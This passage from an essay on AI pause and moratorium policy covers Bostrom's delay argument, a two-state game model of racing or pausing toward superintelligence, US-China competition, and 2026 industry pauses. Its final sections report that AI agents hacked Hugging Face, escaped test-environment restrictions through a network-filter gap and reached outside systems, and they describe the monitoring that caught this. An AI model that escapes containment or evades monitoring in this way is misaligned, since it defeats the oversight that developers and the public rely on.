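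The remedy is to keep some limits after the pause. Gan's preferred policy does this by holding development to its original pace. Keeping limits requires a regulator that still has authority when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement could collapse and leave countries with large stocks of unused computing power, and it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this.

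Enforcing a ban might concentrate power, because it could require a control system that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. At first, inspectors would need to watch only chip factories and large data centres, which is far less intrusive than watching citizens. But as algorithms improved, people could train dangerous systems with fewer chips, and eventually perhaps on ordinary computers. A ban lasting decades might therefore need more intrusive surveillance than a one-year pause would. A race could also concentrate power, by giving one country or company sole control of superintelligence.

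If calls for a pause go unheeded and no disaster follows, the public may ignore the next warning. A bad law could add paperwork without reducing the danger. Campaigns might also radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to unite in opposition and play down the risks. Advocates can protect their credibility by saying in advance what evidence would justify a slowdown. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. It also recommends preparing early, partly because a political backlash against AI could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

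A postponement might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. When the launch date arrives, people may think "not today", and think the same on the next date. Delay could also continue without anyone wavering. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may have good reasons to wait a few more decades, while the old and sick keep dying.

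Bostrom expects competition to prevent a delay unless one actor dominates or an international body controls the timing. A treaty banning development could help by expiring automatically unless its members renewed it, so that supporters of the ban would have to make their case again. But one government could then end the ban by refusing to renew it, even if researchers had made no progress on safety.

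### When a moratorium would serve a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues argue that an international ban might not require governments to put humanity's interests ahead of their own. They model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that pauses and still wins is certain to have a safe one.

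A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. Its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the rival gets nothing if *W* is 1. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*, so *C* measures how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning safely would be.

Racing makes a state more likely to win. In one version of the model, two equally capable states each have a 50 percent chance if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82 percent. The table applies the model's equations to this case, with *W* set to 1.

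| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. When *C* is 5, each wants to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and to race if it doesn't. When *C* is 10, each does better by pausing, even if its rival races.

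To find where these changes happen, let *s* be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, which is 0.85 here. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let *σ* measure uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

It should pause even against a racing rival when

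*C* ≥ *sW*(*e*^*B* − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

With *σ* at 0.1, as in the table, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. To interpret them, suppose a government had to choose between certain defeat and a gamble that would end in either victory or catastrophe. If it would accept at least a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, it will race even when its rival pauses. If it would accept no more than 10 percent, it will pause even when its rival races. Governments in between will do whatever they expect the other side to do, so diplomacy and inspections could decide the outcome.

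Promising the loser a share of the benefits makes a moratorium easier to reach. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A large lead has mixed effects. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, it should pause once *C* reaches about 1, whatever its rival does. But the rival should keep racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its best chance to catch up.

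The model favors a moratorium by assuming that a pause removes all the danger and that nothing is lost by receiving the benefits later. If a pausing winner still had a 5 percent chance of losing control, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2. Counting the deaths during a delay would raise it further for a government that cared about them.

Governments also act on what they believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived cost is rising, and cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. But these steps require little sacrifice, so they show that governments are worried without showing that they would give up a chance to win. Roussel and colleagues also say that competition still dominates.

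### If only one country stops

The usual objection to an American pause is that China would continue. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warning that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition. If China would be no more careful than the United States, an American halt might only change who takes the risk. It could also give an authoritarian government decisive power over everyone else.

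This is a strong argument against stopping indefinitely, but a weaker one against a short pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. The United States could pause for several months and start again if China came too close. That would be enough for the 3.6-month pause that is often optimal in Bostrom's model, but not for the 1.3-year one.

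To use its lead this way, the American government would need to know how close China was. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies collect more information on foreign AI development. It also wants government and industry to develop verification technology together.

Racing might not keep China behind. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If companies spent a pause improving their security, the United States could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most.

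*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) questions whether China is racing at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has allowed some sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China. They also warn that a race could lead to war, because each side might put AI in charge of more military decisions, misjudge the other's strength, or attack for fear of falling permanently behind. If the United States won, its monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator there.

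These are good reasons to avoid provoking a race, but China's present behaviour is limited evidence of what it would do if its main rival stopped just short of superintelligence. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a trailing state sometimes does better by racing even when the leader has paused. Rendall and colleagues accept that China may start racing if it comes to believe a race is under way. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if broader agreements fail, because it would help whichever country finished first keep control of its AI.

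### The pauses and rules of 2026

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can briefly pause some of its training. In August, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes great cost and delays to the company's research. OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

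OpenAI paused training again after another agent escaped its restrictions on 20 September. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, the agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot outside its test environment. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until 1 October. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved, but customers could still use ChatGPT.

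OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, far short of Bostrom's 3.6 months. It had a clear trigger and a practical purpose, and OpenAI resumed once it had better safeguards, which shows that a pause need not become permanent. OpenAI still has one of the strongest public models. But a pause that barely affects a company's position or sales is weak evidence of whether the company would give up its whole lead.

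Not all of OpenAI's rivals joined its August pause. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. Anthropic did pause non-essential training and move about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work after its own models broke out of test environments, according to 北京商报. Each company reacted mainly to its own incidents rather than coordinating a pause.

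Governments have so far been more willing to discuss the danger than to slow down. In September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. Trump then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Bostrom thinks whoever is ahead can use the lead to improve safety, but Trump treats it as a reason to keep going. OpenAI, by contrast, says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

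The United States could pause for longer than the gap between American and Chinese models suggests, because China is short of computing power and would struggle to pull ahead quickly if American companies stopped. A pause would still let China narrow the gap, since Chinese companies could keep making chips.

A new American rule may widen the gap by limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. They had been using these to get around earlier limits on chip imports.

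The rule shows that a government can try to control computing power beyond its own borders, which any ban would require. It is too new to show whether enforcement works. It could make a longer American pause safer by slowing Chinese companies, but it could also convince China that the United States is trying to win a race, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

At home, the White House has relied on voluntary commitments, which it calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. Leading AI companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Neither commitment limits how fast a company can develop its models. The commitments could still make a later slowdown easier to enforce, because the AI Futures Project's proposals depend on auditors who can see how companies use their computing power. The companies and the government have yet to settle whether the new auditors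 will have that much access.
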